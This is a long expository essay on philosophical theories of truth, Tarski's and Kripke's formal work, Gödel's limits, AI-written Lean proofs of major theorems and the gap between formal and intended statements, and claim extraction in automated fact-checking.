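Pluralists might take the variety of methods as evidence for their own view. Douglas Edwards argues that truth works differently in different subjects. In chemistry, he thinks, a sentence is true because the object has a certain property, while in institutional matters the object has the property because the sentence is true. Wyatt's *In defence of the villain* replies that this gets institutions wrong. Jacinda Ardern was prime minister of New Zealand because the Governor-General had appointed her under New Zealand law, not because some English sentence was true. Wyatt seems right. Prime ministers and acids differ, but we can describe the differences without supposing two kinds of truth.

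### Whether truth explains success

Hilary Putnam argued that truth helps to cause success, and so must be more than a logical convenience. He argued from cases like that of Mary, who wants to get to a party and believes it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. She will probably get there if her belief is true, but probably won't if the party is at 1001 Southside Avenue.

We can easily explain Mary's arrival at the party without mentioning truth. She got there because she believed that the party was at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it was at 1001 Northside Avenue. Deflationists treat "people with true beliefs tend to get what they want" as short for an endless list of such explanations, one for each possible belief.

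Critics reply that "metal objects conduct electricity" also covers endless cases, and everyone takes it to show that being metal explains conduction. A deflationist who rejects the comparison has to say that pieces of metal conduct by a shared mechanism, whereas Mary's success depends on where the party is and a baker's success depends on what yeast does to dough. This is plausible, but it relies on the second thesis, which is part of what the critics dispute.

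Philip Kitcher's example of a map is harder for deflationists to answer. A traveller with an accurate map reaches one destination after another, and a separate explanation for each trip seems to miss what the trips have in common, which is that the map matches the streets. Many readers will probably think so, and deflationists can agree that the map matches. But they can deny that this match, between marks on paper and streets, is also what makes it true that lying is bad or that quarks exist. Chase Wrenn even argues that deflationists can explain systematic success better than their rivals.

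### Truth as a norm

If somebody sincerely says that snow is green, and has good evidence for it, what they say is still wrong, because snow is not green. Dummett and Crispin Wright thought that deflationists could not adequately account for this standard of correctness, which goes beyond having a justification.

Wright's argument depends on how "not" works. Nobody has grounds for saying that the coin in the drain landed heads, but that doesn't give anybody grounds for saying that it did not. But if "it landed heads" is not true, then it did not land heads. The deflationists' own schema therefore implies that truth and justification are different.

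Field and Horwich accept this but deny that it counts against their view. The norm in the snow case is that one should not say snow is green when it isn't. To extend this norm to every subject, we need to say "do not assert what is not true", where "true" is again only a device for generalising. This reply seems to succeed against Wright.

Huw Price's version of the objection is harder to answer. He distinguishes a norm of saying only what you believe, a norm of saying only what you have grounds for, and a norm against saying what is not so. He imagines speakers who have only the first two. They could still use "true" to generalise, so its usefulness for generalising can't explain why we have the third norm. Price thinks we need the third norm for disagreement to matter, because without it two people with opposite, well-supported opinions would have nothing to settle.

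Horwich, in *Is truth a normative concept?*, answers by distinguishing concepts that matter for what we ought to do from concepts whose function is itself normative. "Poisonous" is of the first sort, since it matters for what we should eat but describes what a substance does to the body. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) agrees with Price that "true" has a special role in conversation, but explains that role in terms of speakers' authority and does not draw his conclusion against deflationism. Price may well be right that the logic of "true" does not explain the third norm, but a simpler explanation is that people act on what others tell them, and a false report can mislead them however good the evidence for it was.

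The third norm applies in practice to fact-checking. Suppose a system labels a claim true on excellent evidence, and documents released a year later show that the claim was false. Builders who cared only about justification would have nothing to correct, but those who care about truth will record an error and change the verdict. They can write this rule without deciding whether truth has a nature: if the system's verdict was that p, but it is not the case that p, record an error.

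### Truth and meaning

Many philosophers and linguists explain the meaning of a sentence by its truth conditions. On this view, to understand "tachyons can travel back in time" is to know what would make it true. Deflationists instead explain "true" through the schema "'p' is true if and only if p", using sentences we already understand. Dummett objected that the schema cannot explain both meaning and truth at once, and Horwich compares the problem to having one equation with two unknowns.

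Deflationists can respond by explaining meaning without truth, as Brandom does through the role of sentences in reasoning and Horwich through their use. Neither theory is yet as well developed as the truth-conditional approach. Other philosophers deny that there is a conflict. Claire Horisk, for instance, argues that the circle is harmless as long as nobody claims to reduce meaning to something else. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the question as open. This objection should probably worry deflationists most, because so much successful work in linguistics relies on truth conditions.

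Putnam also thought deflationism made disagreement hard to understand. Niels Bohr had some mistaken beliefs about electrons, and a physicist today can disagree with him only if both are talking about electrons. Shields, in *Truth from the Agent Point of View*, builds on this to argue that inquirers hold themselves answerable to a shared target, which brings him close to a correspondence theory. But Putnam's opponent was Richard Rorty, who combined deflationism with the view that each tradition gives words its own meaning. Most of the difficulty in explaining disagreement comes from that second view, which a deflationist can reject.

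### Whether an engineer should care

Rorty liked the pragmatist maxim that what makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy, as Price (2026) recalls. By this standard, the choice between deflationism and correspondence looks idle. Both sides accept the equivalence schema, so on either view the machine has to find out whether p. The correspondence theorist adds that a true claim matches a fact, but the machine could not detect the match without finding out whether p. A team of deflationists and a team of correspondence theorists could use the same sources and the same answer key, and get the same accuracy. (Rorty himself went further and denied that truth is a goal of inquiry at all, according to Knowles (2026). An engineer who wants the system to correct its well-supported mistakes should not follow him.)

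The best argument that the choice does matter is about which claims the system should judge. In *"True" as Ambiguous*, Kölbel (2007) points out that we want to be able to say "everything Kripke says is true" even if one thing Kripke says is that porridge tastes great. The deflationist's "true" therefore has to apply to claims about taste. Someone who thinks true claims represent objective reality may hold that claims about taste are neither true nor false, and so may want a separate label for them. Kölbel concludes that "true" has both senses in ordinary English.

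A label that means "neither true nor false" also creates a logical problem for deflationists. They naturally add that "p" is false if and only if not p. If "p" is neither true nor false, then not p, because "p" is not true, and not not-p, because "p" is not false, which is a contradiction. A deflationist who wants the label has to revise something, and JC Beall does so by distinguishing two kinds of negation. The label "Not Enough Information" causes no such problem, because it describes the evidence.

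Even so, a builder's theory of truth does not determine whether the system should judge "cruelty is wrong". A correspondence theorist who believes in moral facts will want it to judge the claim, while a deflationist may want it to decline, on the grounds that the sentence expresses an attitude and not a belief. The choice of theory should not change how the system is designed to handle claims about capitals, budgets and planets. For claims about morals and taste, the engineer must decide whether there are facts to get right, and neither theory of truth settles that.

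## Defining truth formally: what can be computed and what cannot

Nobody has an exact definition of "true" that covers every English sentence. Tarski published one for the artificial languages of logic in the 1930s. For some subjects, a computer can find out whether a sentence is true just by following his definition, but for others, including arithmetic, no program can do this for every sentence.

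### Tarski's definition

Tarski kept two languages apart. The object language contains the sentences that we want to call true or false, and the metalanguage is the one in which we define "true". If the object language is German and the metalanguage is English, one instance of his schema is:

> "Schnee ist weiß" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

Tarski's requirement that a definition entail every such instance is called Convention T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, the technical problem is to find a single metalanguage formula that entails all the instances. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski's Convention T*, discuss a less famous part of the requirement, that only complete sentences may count as true. This excludes "x improved", for example, which has no truth value until we know who x is.

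For a language with ten sentences, a list is enough to define truth: a sentence is true if it is "snow is white" and snow is white, or it is "grass is red" and grass is red, and so on. But words such as "and" and "not" allow infinitely many sentences, so the definition has to base the truth of long sentences on the truth of their parts. This doesn't work directly for "every patient improved", because removing "every patient" leaves "x improved", which is neither true nor false until x stands for a particular patient.

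Tarski's solution was to define a more general notion, satisfaction, which applies to fragments as well. An assignment picks an object for each variable, for instance Carl for x. The main clauses are:

- An assignment satisfies "x improved" if the patient it picks for x improved.
- It satisfies "not A" if it does not satisfy A.
- It satisfies "A and B" if it satisfies both A and B.
- It satisfies "for every x, A" if A is satisfied whichever object we pick for x, leaving the other variables alone.
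- It satisfies "for some x, A" if there is at least one object we can pick for x that satisfies A.
- A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it.

None of the definition's clauses uses "true" to explain "true", so the definition is not circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* lists avoiding circularity as one of the definition's aims.

Suppose a clinic has five patients, and three of them improved:

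| Patient | Improved? |
| --- | --- |
| Amir | yes |
| Beth | yes |
| Carl | no |
| Dana | yes |
| Emil | no |

"Every patient improved" becomes "for every x, x improved". We check the five patients in turn. Amir and Beth satisfy "x improved" but Carl does not, so the sentence is false. "Some patient improved" becomes "for some x, x improved". Amir satisfies "x improved", so this sentence is true and we don't need to check the other patients.

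Most philosophers read Tarski's theory as a version of the correspondence theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theory makes the truth of a sentence depend on objects and what they are like. But deflationists can accept Tarski's clauses too, since the clauses don't mention facts or any relation of matching.

### Truth in a database

Logicians call a collection of objects with their properties and relations a structure, or a model. If the structure is finite and we know all the basic facts about it, a computer can always work out whether a sentence is true in it, because there are only finitely many combinations of objects to try. With n objects and k nested quantifiers ("every" or "some"), there are at most nᵏ combinations. "Some patient improved at least as much as every patient" has two nested quantifiers, so checking it for a clinic with five patients takes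 at most 25 comparisons.

A database query does much the same thing. SQL, the standard query language, has no simple way to ask whether every patient improved, so a programmer usually searches for any patient not recorded as having improved. If the search finds nobody, the answer is yes. Databases use indexes and other shortcuts to avoid trying every combination.

Such a query usually relies on the closed-world assumption, named by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter in 1978, that whatever the database does not record is false. If the clinic keeps a list of patients who improved and Carl is not on it, the program treats the claim that he improved as false. The assumption is reasonable for an airline's timetable, since an airline lists all its flights. It is riskier for a clinic, because Carl may have recovered and not come back.

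A missing patient can cause a worse error than a missing result. If the clinic deletes everyone who stops attending, and Carl and Emil both stop, the three remaining patients all improved, so the query returns "yes" for "every patient improved". The program has followed Tarski's definition correctly, but for a structure that does not match the clinic. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, the program treats unrecorded facts as unknown and would return something like "Not Enough Information" for Carl.

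### Why arithmetic cannot define its own truth

Tarski's definition also works for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), but following it may take forever. A computer that checks a sentence about every number by trying the numbers one at a time will never finish unless it finds a counterexample.

There is also a limit on where we can write the definition. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers can indirectly be about formulas. Write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A. The diagonal lemma, which comes from Gödel's work, is that for every formula B(x) there is a sentence S for which this holds:

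> S if and only if B(⌜S⌝)

So S is true exactly when its own code number has the property B. Tarski's undefinability theorem follows in a few lines:

1. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that defined truth, so that True(⌜A⌝) if and only if A, for every sentence A.
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)". There is then a sentence L such that L if and only if not True(⌜L⌝).
3. By step 1, True(⌜L⌝) if and only if L.
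4. So L if and only if not L, which is a contradiction.

So no formula of arithmetic defines truth in arithmetic. The same proof works for any language that has "not" and is expressive enough for the diagonal lemma. Gödel had found the result by 1930 and described it in a letter to John von Neumann in 1931, but never published it.

Tarski's undefinability theorem limits what a language can define, whether a person or a machine uses it. A mathematician who could use only the language of arithmetic could not define arithmetical truth. Set theory can define it, and a computer can work in set theory as well as a person can. But set theory can't define truth for all of its own sentences.

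Suppose somebody posts "The bot will label this post false." If the bot labels the post false, the post is true, and if the bot labels it true, the post is false. If the bot declines to answer, the post is also false, but the bot has avoided a mistake. The post has a truth value in each case, and anyone else can give the right verdict afterwards. A human fact-checker would have the same trouble with a post about their own verdict.

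### Why arithmetical truth outruns proof

A computer might avoid the endless search by proving sentences from axioms. Mathematicians usually start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms, like any that people could use in practice, form a computable set, meaning that a program can tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

No computable set of true axioms proves every truth of arithmetic. A program can list all the theorems by checking every finite string of symbols and outputting the conclusion of each one that is a correct proof. For every set that a program can list, there is a formula of arithmetic that defines it. So some formula defines the set of theorems, but by Tarski's theorem no formula defines the set of truths, and the two sets must differ. True axioms have only true consequences, so some truths are not theorems. Gödel's proof of his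 incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, also constructs a particular sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

The same reasoning rules out a program that correctly classifies every sentence of arithmetic as true or false, because such a program could be used to list all the arithmetical truths.

Adding an unprovable truth to the axioms makes it provable, but the larger set of axioms will still leave other truths unprovable. Set theory proves that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but there are truths about numbers that set theory can't prove either.

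In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. He argued that for any machine that proves theorems from consistent axioms, we can construct a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that we can see is true. The usual reply is that we can know the sentence is true only if we know the axioms are consistent, and the machine can already prove "if my axioms are consistent, this sentence is true". People are not especially good at recognising consistency. Frege, for example, worked for years with axioms that Russell found to be inconsistent. The reply seems right, so Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that people can judge more of arithmetic than machines can.

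### The liar and Kripke's theory

English, unlike arithmetic, contains the word "true", so it can express the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true and not true if it is true.

Tarski's answer was a hierarchy of languages, in which each word for truth applies only to sentences at lower levels. Saul Kripke objected in 1975 that people don't assign levels to what they say, and often couldn't, because whether a remark is paradoxical can depend on what someone else happened to say. Suppose the mayor's only remark about the budget is "Everything the treasurer says about the budget is false." If the treasurer has only quoted figures, the mayor has made an ordinary claim that we can check. But if the treasurer's only remark about the budget was "What the mayor says about the budget is true", the two remarks refer to each other, and we can't consistently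 call each of them true or false.

Kripke's theory lets a language contain its own word "true" but leaves some sentences without a value. It builds up the meaning of "true" in stages:

1. At the start, "true" has not yet been applied to anything. "Snow is white" is true because snow is white, but "'Snow is white' is true" has no value.
2. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true, because "snow is white" already is. In the same way, "'Snow is green' is true" becomes false.
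3. Later stages deal with sentences about those sentences, and so on.
4. Eventually, after infinitely many stages, nothing changes any more. At this point, "A is true" has the same value as A for every sentence A.

A compound sentence can get a value before all its parts do. "Snow is white or this sentence is not true" is true because snow is white. The rules for such cases come from a three-valued logic, and they guarantee that once a sentence has a value, it keeps it.

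Kripke called a sentence "grounded" if it gets a truth value, because we can trace its truth or falsity back to sentences that don't mention truth. The liar sentence never gets a value, which leaves a truth-value gap. "This sentence is true" doesn't get one either, although it isn't contradictory.

If the liar sentence has no truth value, it seems right to add that it is not true. But that statement has no truth value in Kripke's language either, so we have to make it from outside the language, much as Tarski said. Kripke's theory would still be useful to a fact-checking program that had to deal with claims about other claims. The program could trace the mayor's remark back to the treasurer's figures and check those, or report that the two remarks only refer to each other.

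### Whether truth adds anything to arithmetic

In the late 1990s, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland used these results against deflationism. They argued that if truth is as insubstantial as deflationists think, adding it to a theory of numbers should produce no new theorems in the theory's original vocabulary. Logicians call such an addition conservative.

Adding only the instances of Tarski's schema to Peano arithmetic is conservative, but it doesn't let us prove generalisations such as "every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true". Since deflationists think the point of the word "true" is to generalise, they should want to prove such things. We can do so by adding Tarski's clauses instead, and allowing "true" to appear in the axioms of induction. (By induction, if 0 has a property and n + 1 has it whenever n does, every number has it.) The argument then goes like this:

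1. Every axiom of Peano arithmetic is true.
2. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so it is not a theorem, and the axioms are consistent.

The conclusion that Peano arithmetic is consistent can be coded as a claim about numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this claim unless its axioms are inconsistent. The theory of truth does prove it, and so adds a new theorem about numbers.

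Hartry Field replied that the new theorem comes from induction, not from truth. Tarski's clauses are conservative if we don't allow "true" in the induction axioms. Field seems to be correct that the extra strength comes from assuming that induction holds for properties we define using "true". He regarded this as an assumption about numbers.

Shapiro could answer that anyone who accepts induction should accept it for every property, so we have assumed nothing new about numbers. But then "true" has only let us describe more properties of numbers than we could before. Deflationists can welcome this, because they think the word exists to let us say things we otherwise couldn't. The argument does refute a deflationist who insists that a good theory of truth must be conservative, but deflationists have no strong reason to insist on that.

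### Proof assistants

No program can decide every question in arithmetic, but programs called proof assistants can check whether a proposed proof is correct. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

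Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. To check a proof, a part of Lean called the kernel computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement. Hales cites a 1997 result that type theory and set theory can each be translated into the other, given some extra axioms about very large sets, so mathematicians used to set theory lose little by switching.

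Lean checks whether a statement is derivable, meaning that it follows from the axioms by the rules, rather than whether it is true. Whatever Lean accepts is true if the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth and the kernel has no relevant bugs. But a statement isn't false just because Lean doesn't accept a proof of it, and by Gödel's theorem some true statements have no proof in Lean.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had at least one soundness bug, the kind that could make it accept a false theorem. One precaution is to run the proof through a separate checker that other people wrote.

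### What AI has proved in Lean

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into Lean or a similar language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In 2026 AI systems began to do this work in days.

In August, AI agents at Anthropic produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

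According to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities and offered encouragement but wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic ran it through two external checkers. Buzzard's first attempt to compile the code ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

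In October, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under human direction produced 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

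This project exposed errors in the published proof, although the classification itself is true. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for this theorem and used a different argument.

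A week later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a whole reference work on algebraic geometry, a text of roughly 7,500 pages.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement is the theorem somebody had in mind. Buzzard gives this example, which he wrote as two lines of Lean that compile without complaint:

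> For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it doesn't require the numbers to be positive, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the false statement in Lean, and anyone who tried would probably notice the missing requirement.

A mistake is more dangerous when it makes a statement too easy to prove. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that every patient over 20 improved, but types 200. No patient is over 200, so the sentence has no counterexample and is true by Tarski's clauses. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but the proof would not show whether any patient improved.

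How hard a statement is to check depends on the definitions it uses, not on the length of its proof. To check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader needs to understand only whole numbers and powers, and a program confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups.

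He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence that the list omits nothing, but weaker evidence that the list isn't too inclusive, because extra groups would make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on it.

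Sometimes the theorem stated in a paper's code is openly not the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems that came with code, around 38, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The 13% measures how often a reader would be wrong to assume that Lean had checked the main theorem because the paper came with Lean code. It is not a rate of faulty translation, since OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the theorem in the code with the one in the paper.

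OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists needed review by a committee of five experts. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the question was whether it is mathematically well defined. On November 3, the reviewers said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether its formal version agreed with the informal one.

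Douglas and colleagues, who had finished their review by November 25, wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof assistant would have detected.

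*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, says that a human still has to check whether a formal statement matches the English one. That may be too strong, since an AI system can also compare the two and could well become better at it than most people. But the comparison depends on what the English means, so it requires judgement and can't be settled by proof. A program can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but this shows that one is right only if somebody has already decided that the other is. Anthropic could check its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem against Mathlib's because human experts had already checked Mathlib.

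## Turning a sentence into a claim that can be checked

Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, so the only doubt about a formal version is whether it means the same thing. A checker given the sentence "Crime doubled after the mayor cut the police budget" must first work out what it claims. The sentence doesn't specify a city, a year or a kind of crime, and it isn't definite enough to be true or false until somebody supplies them.

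### What a sentence leaves open

Pronouns and descriptions need something to refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will take Maya to be the one wearing glasses. But readers who know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses will probably think the second sentence is about Sita.

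Other words, such as "tall", need a standard of comparison. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old boy of 130 cm if we compare him with other children his age, but false if we compare him with people in general.

A claim about change can be checked only over a specific time period. "Unemployment is falling" may be true of the last three months and false of the last year. Its truth may also depend on which edition of the figures the checker uses, because statistical offices revise them. According to Kekatos and colleagues, there is still no accepted formal way to represent the period such a claim covers.

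The scope of a word like "all" or "not" can be unclear too. "All the councillors did not vote for the budget" can mean that none of them did, or only that some did not.

Sentences also take things for granted, which linguists call presupposition. The post about crime presupposes that the mayor cut the budget. Even someone who replies "No, crime did not double after the mayor cut the budget" still seems to accept that there was a cut. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence is false when its presupposition is. Russell thought that "The present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king, while P. F. Strawson thought it is neither true nor false. On either view, a checker who answers only "false" doesn't tell readers which part was wrong.

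A speaker can also convey something that the words don't strictly mean, which Paul Grice called an implicature. For example, the post suggests that the cut caused the crime, but adding "though the cut had nothing to do with it" wouldn't contradict the post. It would if the post had used "because" instead of "after". So a sentence can be literally true while what it implies is false.

### Detecting, rewriting and splitting

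Automated systems usually get from a text to a list of claims in three steps:

1. Detect the sentences that are worth checking. "Good evening, everyone" makes no claim, and "the town hall has a door" makes one that nobody would bother to check.
2. Rewrite each sentence so that it can stand alone, which researchers call decontextualisation.
3. Split the result into small claims that each contain a single fact, often called atomic claims.

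The order of these steps varies. The system in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) picks three central sentences from a document, rewrites them, and then chooses the one most worth checking. Its output scored 26.4 for similarity to claims written by professional fact-checkers, on a scale where identical texts score 100. This was higher than the earlier methods it was compared with, but still low. Some of the gap may be harmless, since the measure compares strings of letters and claims with different wording can mean the same thing.

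*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced Claimify, a system that uses a language model to extract claims. Unlike earlier systems, it looks for sentences that have several plausible readings and checks whether the context shows which one is right. This seems clearly better than silently picking one reading.

### Splitting the post about the mayor

Suppose the post is about a city called Westbrook, whose mayor is Ann Reed. A literal split gives three claims:

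- Crime in Westbrook doubled.
- Mayor Ann Reed cut the Westbrook police budget.
- The doubling came after the cut.

The causal claim has disappeared. With the figures given earlier, this might not matter much, because the first claim is false if "crime" means all recorded offences. But if crime really had doubled, both in this city and in every similar one, and the mayor really had cut the budget, all three claims would be true. A system that approved a sentence whenever its parts were true would then approve the post, and readers who blamed the cut for the crime would think a fact-check had confirmed their view.

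A more generous split would add a fourth claim, that the cut caused the doubling. But a system that is generous about what the author might have meant also has to consider the different meanings of "crime" and "cut". With the original figures, and taking "doubled" loosely, there are eight readings:

| "Crime" | "Cut" | "After" gives only the order | "After" implies a cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
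| All offences | In cash | False | False |
| All offences | In real terms | False | False |
| Robberies | In cash | False | False |
| Robberies | In real terms | Roughly true | Probably false |

There are 16 readings if we also ask whether "doubled" has to be exact, and 32 if we also ask whether to count crimes per resident. A system that accepted a post if any reading was true would accept far too many posts, and one that required every reading to be true would reject most ordinary statements.

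Kekatos and colleagues suggest that a logic solver could help check claims such as "inflation fell by more than three points between Q1 and Q3". The solver would either find a scope in which the claim is true or prove that there isn't one. Such a proof would be very useful. Finding a scope is less helpful, because it doesn't show that the author meant that scope or that readers will assume it. The checker needs context to judge that. For example, if a post about crime appeared under a story about muggings, "crime" probably meant robberies.

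### How often splitting fails

Measured error rates for splitting are fairly low. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims the system extracted from them. Eleven segments (9%) had problems. The meaning changed slightly in five, the split was incomplete in three, a pronoun still had no clear referent in two, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the splits by hand changed the scores only a little.

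Claimify also did well. The original text entailed 99% of the claims it extracted, meaning that they had to be true if the text was. But a system would score better on this test by leaving out the causal claim about the mayor, which doesn't strictly follow from the post, as all three claims in the literal split do. Claimify's evaluation also measured coverage, which is how much of the checkable content a system captures, but an implicature may not count as part of that content.

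Even short sentences can be hard to split. An example in *DecMetrics* (2025) splits "She held a role under John Major" into "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". The first part adds government, which the original doesn't mention, and the second no longer identifies the role.

Leaving a sentence whole is also risky. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system tended to treat some complex statements as single units and accepted them when the evidence supported only part of each.

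Whether splitting improves the verdicts depends on the rest of the system. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on real-world claims that people had split and labelled by hand. Splitting helped when the system had evidence matched to each part and reliable labels for the parts. When the labels were noisy and the evidence was matched only to the whole claim, splitting could make no difference or make the verdicts worse. In the same dataset, 20.3% of the whole claims were false but only 8.3% of the parts. Some gap is expected, because one false part can make a whole claim false. Some claims may also have been false because of how they combined true parts.

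Researchers have tried two fixes. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checking model's own confidence to decide how finely to split a claim, because it found that confidence closely tracked accuracy. This could still fail if the model is confident about literal parts that miss the claim's point. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) still breaks the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, but scores each piece of evidence against the full claim, which restores some of the lost context. It doesn't handle evidence that supports a claim only because something is left out, such as robbery figures given without figures for other crimes.

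Nobody seems to have a general test for whether a claim has been split correctly. Kekatos and colleagues found no criterion in the works they surveyed for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a split that preserves truth might lose an implicature.

### What fact-checkers can check

Human fact-checkers face the same choices, and some critics think they make them badly. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers naively assume that political facts are unambiguous. They criticized fact-checkers for how they select claims, for merging several claims under one verdict, and for issuing verdicts on predictions and causes.

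If fact-checkers choose claims unsystematically, their ratings may give a false impression of how honest each politician is. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, defended the practice partly on the grounds that fact-checks exist to inform people about particular claims, not to show who lies most. This is a good reply for individual verdicts, since a badly chosen claim can still receive the right verdict. It is weaker when someone adds up the verdicts, or trains a program on them and assumes that they represent political speech in general. Selection does seem to be informal. Buholcs (2025), in *Latvian Fact-Checkers and the Contested Field*, interviewed eight fact-checkers from five organisations and found that they had no exact formula for choosing claims. They tended to drop claims on which they couldn't reach a reasonably certain conclusion, so published verdicts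 probably underrepresent the hard cases.

If a fact-checker merges a politician's five claims and rates the whole statement "half true", readers may think each claim is half true when some are true and others false. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 checks by PolitiFact, a prominent American fact-checker. In 279 of them (33%), PolitiFact gave a single rating to a statement containing several claims.

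But splitting everything isn't a solution either. Uscinski and Butler accepted that checkers sometimes have to merge claims to put them in context, and concluded that fact-checking is highly subjective because people in politics can legitimately disagree about the right context. Nieminen and Sankari suggest a way to reduce the problem. Suppose a politician gives correct average salaries for politicians and teachers, but the comparison is unfair. The checker can state the comparison as a separate claim and rate that, instead of rating the two figures "half true". A checker could do the same with the mayor's post by writing out "the budget cut caused the rise in crime" and checking it separately. The checker would still have to judge what the post implies, but readers could see that judgement and disagree with it.

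Predictions and causes need different treatment. "Crime will double next year" may well have a truth value already, but nobody can look it up, so a checker can assess only the grounds for it. Nieminen and Sankari count claims about the future as uncheckable, along with vague claims, value judgements and several other types, and they found 92 checks (11%) of claims they considered uncheckable. (Their list also includes tautologies such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which seems wrong. Such sentences are easy to check, just not worth checking.)

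Causal claims are rightly not on their list. The evidence from similar cities bears directly on whether the budget cut caused the crime. It may not settle the question, because the cities could differ in ways nobody measured, but we should then give a less confident verdict rather than none.

Amazeen also argued that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised, partly by drawing examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly, and presented a study in which fact-checkers agreed to a high degree. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), Amazeen's evidence of consistency came from political advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 US presidential elections. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree. Uscinski was right, but this doesn't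 show that the checks were inaccurate. Nieminen and Sankari cite a 2018 study by Lim, which found that fact-checkers agreed well about obvious truths and falsehoods but less well about ambiguous statements.

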